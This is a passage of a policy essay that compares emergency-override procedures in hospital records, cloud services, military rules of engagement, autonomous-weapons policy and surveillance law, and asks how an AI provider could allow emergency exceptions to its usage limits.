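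*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital whose system relied heavily on exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures from a Norwegian study that appears to be the same one. In 2014 Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) tested the systems of four hospital trusts for *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*.

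The most detailed recent evidence comes from My Health Record, Australia's national system of online health summaries. Patients can restrict access with a code, and clinicians may override the restriction to prevent a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The national auditor, ANAO, examined these overrides in 2019. The privacy regulator, OAIC, surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used them in 2022 and published the results in 2024 in *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*.

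| Source | Overrides | Review | Improper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostad and Edsberg | About half of 100,000 records, by 45 percent of users (second-hand figures) | Log too large and reasons too vague to audit easily | No reliable count |
| Riksrevisjonen | No total | One trust of four checked emergency access monthly | 5 to 159 recorded breaches of all kinds per trust in three years |
| ANAO | About 0.1 percent of accesses | The operator queried every override, but some users never replied | Some replies suggested a breach |
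| OAIC | 6,557 in 2022 | Fewer than 13 percent of organisations surveyed checked access logs | 5 percent of organisations gave only unauthorised reasons |

The gap between the first Norwegian figure and the Australian one is probably due more to the ordinary access rules than to the honesty of the staff. In Australia, any registered organisation treating a patient can open the record unless the patient has restricted it, and by June 2019 patients had set a code on only 0.1 percent of records, so staff rarely need an override. At the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied, the ordinary rules did not fit the daily work, and staff used the exceptions routinely.

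Overrides can be mostly unnecessary even when they are rare. The Australian National Audit Office found that only 8.2 percent of overrides opened a record on which the patient had set extra restrictions. The other records had nothing to override, so the users had probably misunderstood the button. Some clinics and pharmacies later told the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner that they used it when the patient had consented, although the patient could have given them the access code.

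The 5 percent in the table is a self-reported share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how many overrides were improper. The regulator chose these organisations because the operator's logs showed that each had used the override in 2022, yet 65 percent of those that answered the question said they had not. An organisation that doesn't know it has used an override can't say whether it had a good reason. The survey prompted some organisations to review their overrides, and they found possible misuse.

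### Why frequent overrides defeat review

Suppose a hospital's staff use the override 50,000 times a month, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each use. Checking them all would take more than 4,000 hours, the work of about 26 full-time employees. If the hospital can spare only 100 hours, it can check 1,200, and someone who snoops once has about one chance in 40 of being checked. With 205 overrides, the number in Australia in March 2019, one person could check them all in 17 hours.

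Frequent use also makes each log entry less informative. A reviewer has reason to ask about an employee's only override in a year, but when half the staff override the system routinely, an override looks like ordinary work and employees have little reason to explain it carefully. The Norwegian systems offered a list of reasons that staff said did not match their work. Staff could get past the list by typing any word or even a single character, so a reviewer often could not tell whether they had needed the record.

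Review is possible when overrides are few, but someone still has to act on the results. The Australian operator wrote to the organisation responsible for each override. Some did not reply and others described what might have been a breach, but the operator reported none of them to the privacy regulator. Overrides rose from 205 in March 2019 to an average of about 546 a month in 2022, although the system probably had more users by then.

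Organisations' own records of emergency access were also poor. All but one of those that told the OAIC they recorded every instance appeared to have missed some. The operator's automatic log was more complete, but it could not show what the emergency was. A reviewer therefore needs both the automatic log and the user's explanation.

### Making overrides rarer

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), recommended basing ordinary access rules on how care is delivered. For example, when a ward refers a patient to a heart specialist, the referral could open the record to that specialist. A standing exception would then cover predictable needs, and staff would use the override only for unexpected ones. The recommendation is sensible, but there is little evidence of how much such changes have reduced overrides in working hospitals.

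A hospital can also reduce its number of emergency overrides without improving anything, so a low number is reassuring only if the ordinary rules still block some access. Oslo University Hospital did not use emergency access at all when the Auditor General tested it. But staff in its addiction department, which had an older system, could open almost any record by giving a reason under a category that was not called emergency access.

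Hospitals can also use software to choose which accesses to check. The software can compare the log with appointments and referrals, clear the accesses that have an obvious explanation, and send the rest to a person. In 2014, all four Norwegian trusts acknowledged that manual checks were unlikely to catch snooping, and they were waiting for a statistical method. By November 2025, at least one trust in southern Norway was adding statistical analysis to its log procedure (Hovind, 2025, *Bruk og behandling av logger*).

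Denmark's capital region, Region Hovedstaden, tried a similar approach for six weeks in September and October 2025. Its hospitals reported back on every access that automatic filters had flagged for local investigation. The region concluded that the filters were effective and that hospitals had become more consistent in reporting improper access as a data breach. This was the region's assessment of its own system, and it does not show how much improper access the filters missed.

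Designers can also limit which records an override opens. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes that the system verify evidence of an emergency, then release only the records relevant to it. A doctor treating a heart attack would not see old psychiatric notes. This would reduce the harm from snooping, but the software might hide a note the doctor needs, such as a record of a drug that affects the heart.

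A time limit is simpler, provided the override applies only to the person who used it. When an employee at the University Hospital of North Norway gave a reason for opening a record, colleagues in other departments could also open it for 24 hours without giving a reason.

### Getting caught

Hospitals have punished staff for misusing records. The University Hospital of North Norway dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings over 22 breaches recorded between 2011 and 2013. The other three trusts had no overview of what happened to the staff responsible. In Britain, 11 health service employees lost their jobs and 14 received warnings for opening records connected with the Nottingham knife attacks, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026). These cases concern improper access in general, and many may not have involved an override.

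The threat of dismissal has not stopped staff from snooping on patient records. *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (ICO, 2026) reports that health organisations told the UK's privacy regulator of more than 300 cases of unauthorised access between January and 12 November 2026. The number may reflect better detection as well as more snooping. But a severe penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught, and a nurse who looks up a neighbour runs less risk because hospitals often check most closely who opens the records of people in the news. Oslo's regular checks, for example, covered mainly high-profile patients.

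Patients are often better placed to notice snooping. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim said it had discovered snooping through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Norwegian patients have a right to see who has opened their records, and Australians can ask for a text message when someone uses emergency access. People affected by a military or surveillance use of AI would rarely know about it, so they could not report it.

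### When a cloud provider has to ask

In cloud computing, the customer sometimes gives live approval. A company that keeps its data on Microsoft's or Google's computers may not want the provider's engineers to read it. Under Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see a customer's data to fix a problem must ask the customer first, and the request expires if nobody answers. Google's Access Approval works similarly.

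Microsoft makes an exception for emergencies that its standard procedures don't cover, such as a major outage. It calls these "break glass" events and says they are rare and mostly do not require access to customer data. Google offers customers a log of its staff's access, called Access Transparency, which gives a reason for each entry. One of these reasons is responding to an alert about the service's reliability.

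The exception makes sense because an outage can affect thousands of customers, and waiting for each to answer could prolong it. But Microsoft accepts a customer's veto only when there is time to ask, so the exception also weakens an AI provider's case for wanting customers to call before they act in an emergency.

Emergency access also gives attackers a target. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) criticises accounts that permanently hold powerful permissions in case of an emergency, because an attacker who takes over the account gets the permissions too. It recommends emergency accounts that can only request temporary access, with approval from several people and an immediate alert to the security team. Requiring approval brings back some of the delay that break-glass access is meant to avoid, but two approvers on the same shift might need only seconds, and neither has to work for the AI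 provider.

### What an AI override would need

A hospital's system can detect an override because it has blocked access to the record. If an AI usage limit exists only in the contract, the software doesn't block anything, so the log won't show which uses were forbidden unless the customer adds a button or form for declaring an emergency. A user who skipped that step would be in breach even if the emergency was real, which gives honest users a reason to declare it.

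The log must also identify a person. Staff at two of the four Norwegian trusts had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so a reviewer could have blamed the wrong employee. A military unit that shares one account would have the same problem. If software sends requests to the model automatically, the log should name the officer who authorised the override as well as the program that used it.

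Someone independent of that officer must be able to read and understand the log. The provider cannot do this on a classified network where it does not see how its model is used, so the reviewer would need a security clearance and access to the prompts, the model's answers and the officer's account of the emergency. A civilian hospital fighting ransomware could let the provider review its log directly, as long as the log contained no patient data.

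If a utility's engineers break the glass every week to analyse malware, the need is no longer unforeseen, just as a hospital's need for an experimental drug is no longer unforeseen the second time it uses that drug in an emergency. The provider should then either write a standing exception or openly refuse the use. The count of overrides would also have to include uses that a customer had moved into another category, as Oslo's example shows.

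Finally, people must be able to limit or repair the harm from a wrong override afterward. If a hospital's technicians wrongly use a model to take apart a suspicious program, the provider can withdraw their access and little harm is done. But no review can reverse a mistaken strike on a missile launcher's crew. In Povey's terms, such a strike is a dangerous action, which the override should not unlock.

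## Rules of engagement and authority delegated in advance

A ship or patrol under attack may lose its radio, or have only seconds to respond, so armed forces cannot refer every decision to headquarters. They issue rules of engagement, orders on when troops may use force and when they must ask first. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference for American military lawyers, these rules help commanders in the field follow national policy, particularly when they may be unable to reach higher authority.

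The Standing Rules of Engagement are the general rules for American forces abroad. The Department of Defense (2023) released a 2005 copy, with many passages blacked out, after a freedom of information request. The rules give permission in advance for self-defence and require live approval for some other actions.

### Self-defence as standing permission

Under the rules of engagement, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a commander who holds fire while waiting for permission may be failing in a duty. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property designated by American authorities. It also includes force used to stop American troops from carrying out their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force.

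The definition adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The Texas abortion exception likewise does not require imminent danger. In the military, someone at any level can decide, based on the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent.

The permission depends on these conditions, and an attack need not match a listed scenario. The rules for air and sea operations give examples of behaviour that may show hostile intent, but state that "no list of actions" will define it in all cases. A chart of warning signs for attacks in space is explicitly not a checklist. Michael objected that Anthropic could not list every exception in advance, but the Pentagon doesn't try to list every case for its own most important permission.

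Three principles limit the force a unit may use. It should warn the attacker and offer a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". It may use force only while the hostile act or intent continues. It should use no more force than a decisive response requires. Because the duty to warn depends on the time available, the same rule works for a boat 20 minutes away and one 20 seconds away.

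Self-defence can be interpreted broadly. Troops may pursue an attacker who remains a threat, so a commander might reasonably consider it self-defence to destroy a launcher that is preparing a second missile, even though it has a crew. Corn argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the rules' approach to self-defence has become confused with the authority to attack. An AI contract that permitted any use "in self-defence" would have the same problem.

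### Actions that require a request

Beyond self-defence, a commander abroad may use any lawful weapon or tactic for the mission unless a superior has restricted it or its use requires approval. Commanders adjust this default with "supplemental measures". They can impose some limits themselves but must ask the Secretary of Defense for certain extra powers.

Only the Secretary may approve operations to intercept ships at sea. The Secretary must also authorise offensive information operations that would affect foreign navigation devices in peacetime. These operations can usually wait, and a mistake could start a diplomatic crisis. The same reasoning may have influenced Hegseth's review of Ukrainian long-range strikes. But only the President or the Secretary may authorise American troops to defend foreign forces, and an attack on an ally can be as sudden as one on an American unit, so that permission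 is useful only if commanders have it before the attack.

The default is reversed for most operations inside the United States, such as supporting civil authorities or guarding bases. Troops there need the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic the rules do not already allow, although they keep the right of self-defence. The stricter default makes sense because a mistake there is more likely to hurt American civilians.

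Commanders must also notify the Secretary when they make approved rules stricter for their own troops, so the Pentagon can learn that a unit is being more cautious than its orders require. Texas had no similar way to find out that hospital lawyers had narrowed its abortion exception.

Under the rules, nobody may interpret an international agreement as limiting American forces' right of self-defence. The Pentagon was therefore unlikely to accept a software contract that appeared to limit it. But a commander barred by a usage limit from using Claude can still defend the base by other means.

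### The shootdown order on 11 September 2001

Before 11 September 2001, the military understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order an airliner shot down, according to the 9/11 Commission. Exercises assumed that the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it. If hijackers took over an airliner, air traffic controllers were supposed to tell their managers, who would tell the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA would then ask the Pentagon for an escort, which the Secretary's office would have to approve.

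That morning, controllers in Boston skipped this chain and called the north-eastern sector of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. The sector's commander asked Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". This was in effect a break-glass decision. It was easy to justify because fighters can turn back.

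| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:37 | Boston controllers tell the sector about the first hijacking |
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the World Trade Center as the sector launches fighters |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the second tower |
| 9:37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon |
| About 9:58 | Vice President Dick Cheney reaches the White House shelter; he later recalls getting President George W. Bush's agreement to a shootdown soon afterward |
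| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight the hijackers |
| 10:07 | The sector learns that hijackers had taken United 93 |
| 10:10 | Pilots over Washington hear "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | An aide asks Cheney for authority to engage an approaching aircraft, and Cheney gives it |
| 10:14 to 10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly passes the authority to the Pentagon's command centre |
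| 10:18 to 10:20 | Cheney telephones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | Arnold's staff send the order to the sector |

Cheney decided "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff. The delays came before and after the decision. Bush could not reach key officials, and his line to the shelter kept cutting off. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, had gone to the Pentagon's car park to help with the rescue. The FAA did not join the Pentagon's conference call until 10:17.

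Cheney's authorization took another 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The commission estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not fought back. The order reached the sector at 10:31, eight minutes after the latest estimated arrival.

Even then, the sector's officers did not pass the shootdown order to the pilots over Washington and New York. The commander said he had not understood its ramifications, and two other officers were unsure how pilots would, or should, carry it out. The pilots had orders only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Those over Washington did not know that the threat came from hijacked airliners, and their leader thought Russia might have attacked with a cruise missile. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Rumsfeld that the pilots had received the shootdown order.

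Live approval can therefore fail even if the person in charge says yes immediately. The people who have to act also need to know what the approval covers, and they are unlikely to work this out during an attack if they have never practised it. If someone at Anthropic told an officer by phone to "go ahead", the officer might not know which uses of Claude were allowed, or for how long.

A second group of pilots had the opposite problem and flew over the same city under very different rules. General David Wherley of the District of Columbia Air National Guard received instructions through a Secret Service agent. Wherley told pilots taking off from Andrews Air Force Base from 10:42 onward to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about these fighters, and the commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about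 them either.

At about 10:30 Cheney had also authorised an attack on an aircraft reported to be five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. The helicopter's crew may have survived because of the same confusion that would have kept the fighter pilots from stopping United 93.

One rule written in advance did pass authority down the chain of command that morning. A preliminary staff paper, the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, concluded that raising the military's alert level to DEFCON 3 automatically brought "transitional" rules of engagement into force. By 10:46, General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, therefore had clear authority to order a shootdown, but the last hijacked aircraft had crashed 43 minutes earlier. Tying an exception to a formal alert saves people from drafting an order in a crisis, but someone still has to declare the alert in time.

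### Delegation to the generals

Later that month the Pentagon authorized two Air Force generals to order an airliner shot down if it appeared to threaten a city, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001). Arnold was responsible for the continental United States and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz for Alaska. "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the president," Eberhart said in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*. Otherwise, standing orders applied at the regional level. A report carried by Fox News (2015) adds that the generals could act without consulting their superiors only as a last resort.

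This arrangement requires live approval only when there is time for it. The general must estimate how long it would take to reach the President, but NORAD can rehearse the call and measure the delay, whereas companies using the old arms export exemption could only guess. The decision also stays with a named general rather than the pilot, so someone outside the cockpit still looks at the evidence.

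A NORAD spokesman refused to describe when a general might act alone, because doing so would reveal too much about the country's defences. A provider and a military customer could also keep the conditions of an exception confidential, as long as the people who might use the exception knew its conditions.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

When a missile is 90 seconds away, even a regional general may be too slow to respond, and the defence may depend on weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs these weapons and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Under Secretary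 for Research and Engineering, Michael's position, is one of the officials who decide on development.

Some defensive weapons do not need this senior review. The main exemption has four conditions:

1. An operator supervises the weapon and can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.
2. It selects and engages "materiel targets", which means equipment.
3. Its purpose is local defence against attacks that are time-critical, or saturation attacks, which use enough weapons to overwhelm the defenders.
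4. It protects a base where people are present, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. It does not require the attack to be time-critical.

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval under the ordinary purchasing rules. The directive also requires the Pentagon to document why an exemption applies, before development and again before deployment. Commanders cannot later use or modify the weapon outside the exemption without the senior approval that the exemption waived. Most of the scrutiny therefore happens before an attack, when officials have time for it.

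For weapons that do need senior review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it "in cases of urgent military need" if one of four senior officials asks. Live approval is workable here because developing or deploying a weapon normally takes months or years. But the directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. The law on emergency arms sales has a similar gap.

### Missiles, drones and the exemption

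Both of Michael's examples fit the exemption closely. A hypersonic missile approaching a base is a time-critical attack, and a swarm of drones is a saturation attack. Neither carries people. A supervised system defending the base against them would not need senior review.

Defending against the intercontinental missile in the Washington Post's version of the exchange fits the exemption less well, because protecting a whole city is hard to describe as local defence of a base. An autonomous strike on a crewed launcher would fall outside the exemption, since it would not be meant to intercept an attack already under way.

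This directive from Michael's own department distinguishes defensive from offensive weapons by their intended use, although he had denied any such distinction. An exception for missile defence could have copied the Pentagon's wording, which military lawyers already know. Michael could hardly have called that exception unworkable without criticising Pentagon policy.

Anthropic would have needed to change the term "materiel targets", though, because it does not exclude killing people. A fighter jet is materiel even with a pilot inside. "Objects with nobody aboard" would come closer to what Anthropic wanted. The exemption would also not help against a cyberattack, because the directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities.

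The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse categories of autonomous weapon. The House's draft defence bill would also require an update, the Arms Control Association reports. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

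Part of OpenAI's published agreement refers to the directive without specifying a version, and yearly reviews would make that approach riskier. A contract that copied the exemption's wording would keep the same meaning after the Pentagon revised its policy.

In November, Hegseth also issued a corrected version of a memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's approvals for buying and deploying counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). For a base facing a drone swarm, faster approvals could matter more than any exception in an AI contract, because its crew cannot use weapons that have not arrived.

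### Airliners and allied jets

Permission to fire quickly can also lead to killing the wrong people. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired at the jet. The Pentagon then stressed to its captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off nearby on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The crew mistook it for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

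The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's radar system had worked properly. Its data showed an aircraft climbing, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending toward the ship. The inquiry attributed their misreading of the data to stress and the expectation of an attack. It concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, and faulted Iran for letting an airliner fly near the fighting.

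Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire, and they had agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. They did not catch the mistake because they relied on the ship's report and had no radar picture of their own. The captain of the Sides, another American ship nearby, had his own radar picture and had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. An AI provider that knows only what its customer says on the telephone would be in the same position as Rogers's superiors.

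During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Both errors began with the Patriot system, which had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The crew of the battery that destroyed the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry blamed a combination of factors. The criteria for identifying missiles were too broad, and the rules of engagement were too weak to stop the crew firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence. The crew's training was inadequate, and the battery had no proper link to the wider air defence network. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably also failed.

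The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. Iraq's attacks were light, with Patriots engaging nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms over that many flights. Even if it detected all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

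A Patriot battery defending troops against missiles could meet all four conditions of the directive's main exemption. One condition is human supervision, which offers little protection if the operator has a minute to decide and no independent information. An exception for automatic defence should therefore also depend on what else is in the sky. Firing automatically makes more sense when hundreds of drones are approaching and friendly aircraft have left the area than when a base expects one missile among thousands of friendly flights.

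### Whether tight rules endanger troops

Soldiers have long complained that restrictive rules make them hesitate under fire. On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into a Marine barracks in Beirut, killing 241 American service members. The guards were carrying unloaded weapons and could not stop the truck in time. A Pentagon commission concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a mind-set that left the Marines less ready for such an attack. Hegseth made a similar argument when he promised to free troops from restrictive rules.

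The usual reply is that the rules permit more than troops think. The Standing Rules never take away a unit's right to defend itself, and the Navy's investigation of the attack on the Stark found that the rules in force had allowed the ship to defend itself. But soldiers seldom read the full rules. They usually get a summary on a pocket card, and if the summary is cautious, they may hesitate even when the rules would let them fire. The Standing Rules require clear drafting and enough training to prevent such hesitation.

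Restrictions on other uses of force can also protect troops, though less directly. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, limited air strikes on houses because he believed killing civilians created more insurgents. Troops who might have wanted an air strike bore the risk immediately, while any benefit would come later and be harder to measure. McChrystal still allowed strikes in self-defence when troops had no other effective option.

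The complaint is therefore stronger against a usage limit that an officer must interpret during an attack than against one that clearly permits defending the base. But the officer also has to know about that permission. If a unit's instructions for Claude mention only the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, its members may hesitate to use the model against a missile even though the contract allows it.

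## Laws that let officials act first and seek approval afterwards

Some laws normally require officials to get outside approval before they act, but let them start without it in an emergency. This is similar to a hospital's break-glass procedure, except that officials must bring each use to a reviewer rather than just record it in a log that might go unread. The European Union's AI Act makes this exception for police facial recognition and for AI systems that have not yet been assessed. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act make it for surveillance. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, has a related rule for patents.

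| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Reviewer | If the reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Police cannot get authorisation in time | Request within 24 hours | A judge or independent authority | Police stop and delete the data and results |
| AI Act, Article 46 | Exceptional public security reasons, or an imminent threat to life or safety | Request during or after the use, without undue delay | The authority that supervises AI products | Officials stop and discard the results |
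| FISA | No time to get a court order | Application within seven days | A judge of the surveillance court | Surveillance ends and the government may not use the results as evidence |
| Investigatory Powers Act | Urgent need for a warrant | Decision by the end of the third working day | A Judicial Commissioner | The warrant lapses and the commissioner may order destruction |
| TRIPS, Article 31 | National emergency or extreme urgency | Notice as soon as reasonably practicable | A court or other independent authority | National law decides |

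### Facial recognition and unassessed AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. In urgent cases, police may start first if they request authorisation within 24 hours, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm.

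The European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, limits urgency to cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. Police must also explain why they could not ask earlier, which American waivers for emergency arms sales do not address. If the judge refuses, police must delete the results and any data the system collected. They may keep material they lawfully obtained under another law.

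The 24-hour limit applies to the request for approval, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the decision. If a judge takes three days to decide, officials could keep using the cameras to search for faces in the meantime, unless national law forbids it.

AI systems that the EU AI Act calls high-risk normally need an assessment before anyone may sell or use them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, police and civil protection authorities may use an unassessed system in an emergency and request authorisation during or after its use. Even if the emergency is real, the supervising authority may grant authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object.

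The Act treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. If an earthquake overwhelms a call centre, officials might switch on an unassessed system to decide which callers get an ambulance first. If the authority later refuses authorisation, the officials must stop using the system and discard its rankings. But by then ambulances will already have been sent according to those rankings, and a caller whom the system wrongly ranked last may have died.

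Article 5's rules on facial recognition have applied since 2 February 2025, and Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act without changing the urgency wording of either article. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The emergency exception therefore applies before most of the duties it relaxes.

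None of this would have applied to a dispute like Anthropic's, even in Europe, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### Emergency surveillance in the United States

FISA normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1805(e), the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance first if there is no time to get an order and the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge of the court when authorising the surveillance, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

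Congress has lengthened this deadline twice, from 24 hours in the original 1978 law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. A longer deadline lets lawyers prepare a fuller application, but it also lets unapproved surveillance run longer. Surveillance must end after seven days if the court has not approved it, which prevents a slow court from prolonging it, as a slow judge can under Article 5 of the AI Act.

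If the court refuses approval, the government may not use the information, or evidence derived from it, in any trial or other proceeding. It also may not use information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. These limits remove most of the benefit of acting first when the government wants a prosecution, but less when it wants intelligence, because agencies may still act on what they learned about foreigners.

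Few figures on emergency use are public. In March 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there had been more than 170 emergency authorisations since the attacks of September 2001, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The Attorney General must report to committees of Congress how many emergency surveillances took place and how many the court later approved or denied, but the court's published yearly statistics do not count emergency cases separately.

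### Urgent warrants in Britain

British law requires a "double lock" for the more intrusive surveillance powers. A minister or police chief cannot issue a warrant until an independent Judicial Commissioner has approved it, according to the UK Government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Commissioners hold or have held high judicial office. In urgent cases, the warrant takes effect first, and a commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after it is issued. A warrant issued on a Friday can run until Wednesday night without a commissioner's approval.

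If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy the material it collected, or can restrict how the agency uses it. British courts generally cannot hear intercepted communications as evidence, so destruction is the more effective remedy. What the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, so officers have less reason to hesitate than the Texas doctors who feared prosecution.

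British and American law both let an urgent wiretap begin before a judge approves it, but a senior official must approve it first. In Britain, a minister decides on the urgent interception warrant, and under FISA, the Attorney General decides. Postponing the judge's approval can save hours or days.

The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016), who then oversaw British wiretapping, gave examples of urgent cases, including a credible threat to life within 24 hours, a large drug delivery due in the same period and a unique chance to obtain vital intelligence. A unique chance is much easier to claim than a threat to life, since almost any conversation happens only once.

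The latest figures are for 2024, in the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that now oversees these powers. Equipment interference means hacking a phone or computer, and intrusive surveillance includes hiding a microphone in someone's home.

| Power | Authorised in 2024 | Urgent | Urgent share | Refusals, urgent or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
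| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance by police and similar agencies | 203 | 9 | 4.4% | 0 |

The annual report does not give the number of refusals that concerned urgent warrants. IPCO asks public authorities for that number for interception, so it could presumably publish it. If every refusal concerned an urgent warrant, which is the upper limit, commissioners rejected 0.4 percent of urgent interception warrants and 1.4 percent of urgent hacking warrants. They also refused few applications in 2023 and earlier years, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

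In 2015, before the double lock, 80 of 3,059 interception warrants were urgent, or 2.6 percent. By 2024 the share had more than tripled, although the total number of warrants had hardly changed. One likely reason is that the ordinary procedure now has an extra step, so more cases cannot wait for it. But the old and new systems define the urgent procedure differently, and the threats may have changed too. Adding an approval step to an AI contract would probably still lead more customers to use the emergency exception.

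IPCO also gives live approval on a large scale, deciding more than 320,000 applications for communications data in 2024. This data shows who contacted whom and when, but not usually what they said. IPCO aims to answer the most urgent applications it handles, called Priority 2, within six working hours. In even more urgent cases, the police or other authority decides for itself.

Some authorities misused the faster service. The share of applications marked Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 percent, and this delayed routine cases. After IPCO raised this with the police, the share fell to 18 percent by November. An AI provider that offers a faster service for emergencies would need to watch for the same misuse.

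### What a low refusal rate can show

A low refusal rate, like the FDA's for experimental drugs, shows that reviewers rarely block a use outright, but not whether their judgment is sound.

Suppose officials in one country use an emergency power 1,000 times, five of those uses are unjustified, and the reviewer catches all five. In another country, 50 of 1,000 uses are unjustified, and the reviewer catches only five. Both reviewers refuse 0.5 percent of uses, so someone independent would have to re-examine a random sample of the approved cases to tell the countries apart.

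Refusals are also only a small part of what reviewers change. In 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications but asked for clarification in 93 others, most of which were approved after the applicant explained or revised the request. For communications data, IPCO rejected only 65 applications but returned 29,129, about one in 11, for more work. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown the data were necessary.

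Other countries show a similar pattern. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge of the American surveillance court, told the Senate that 24.4 percent of matters in a three-month period had involved substantive changes after the court intervened. Outright refusals had been extremely rare. According to The Canadian Press (2026), Canada's intelligence commissioner fully approved 13 of 14 authorisations in 2025 and partly approved the other. He said the agencies had made adjustments in response to his concerns.

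These corrections are most valuable before a use begins. If a judge narrows a wiretap request from ten telephones to three in advance, seven people avoid surveillance, but if the judge does so three days after an urgent warrant, the agency may already have listened to all ten. Counting only the few refusals therefore understates what is lost when review comes afterwards.

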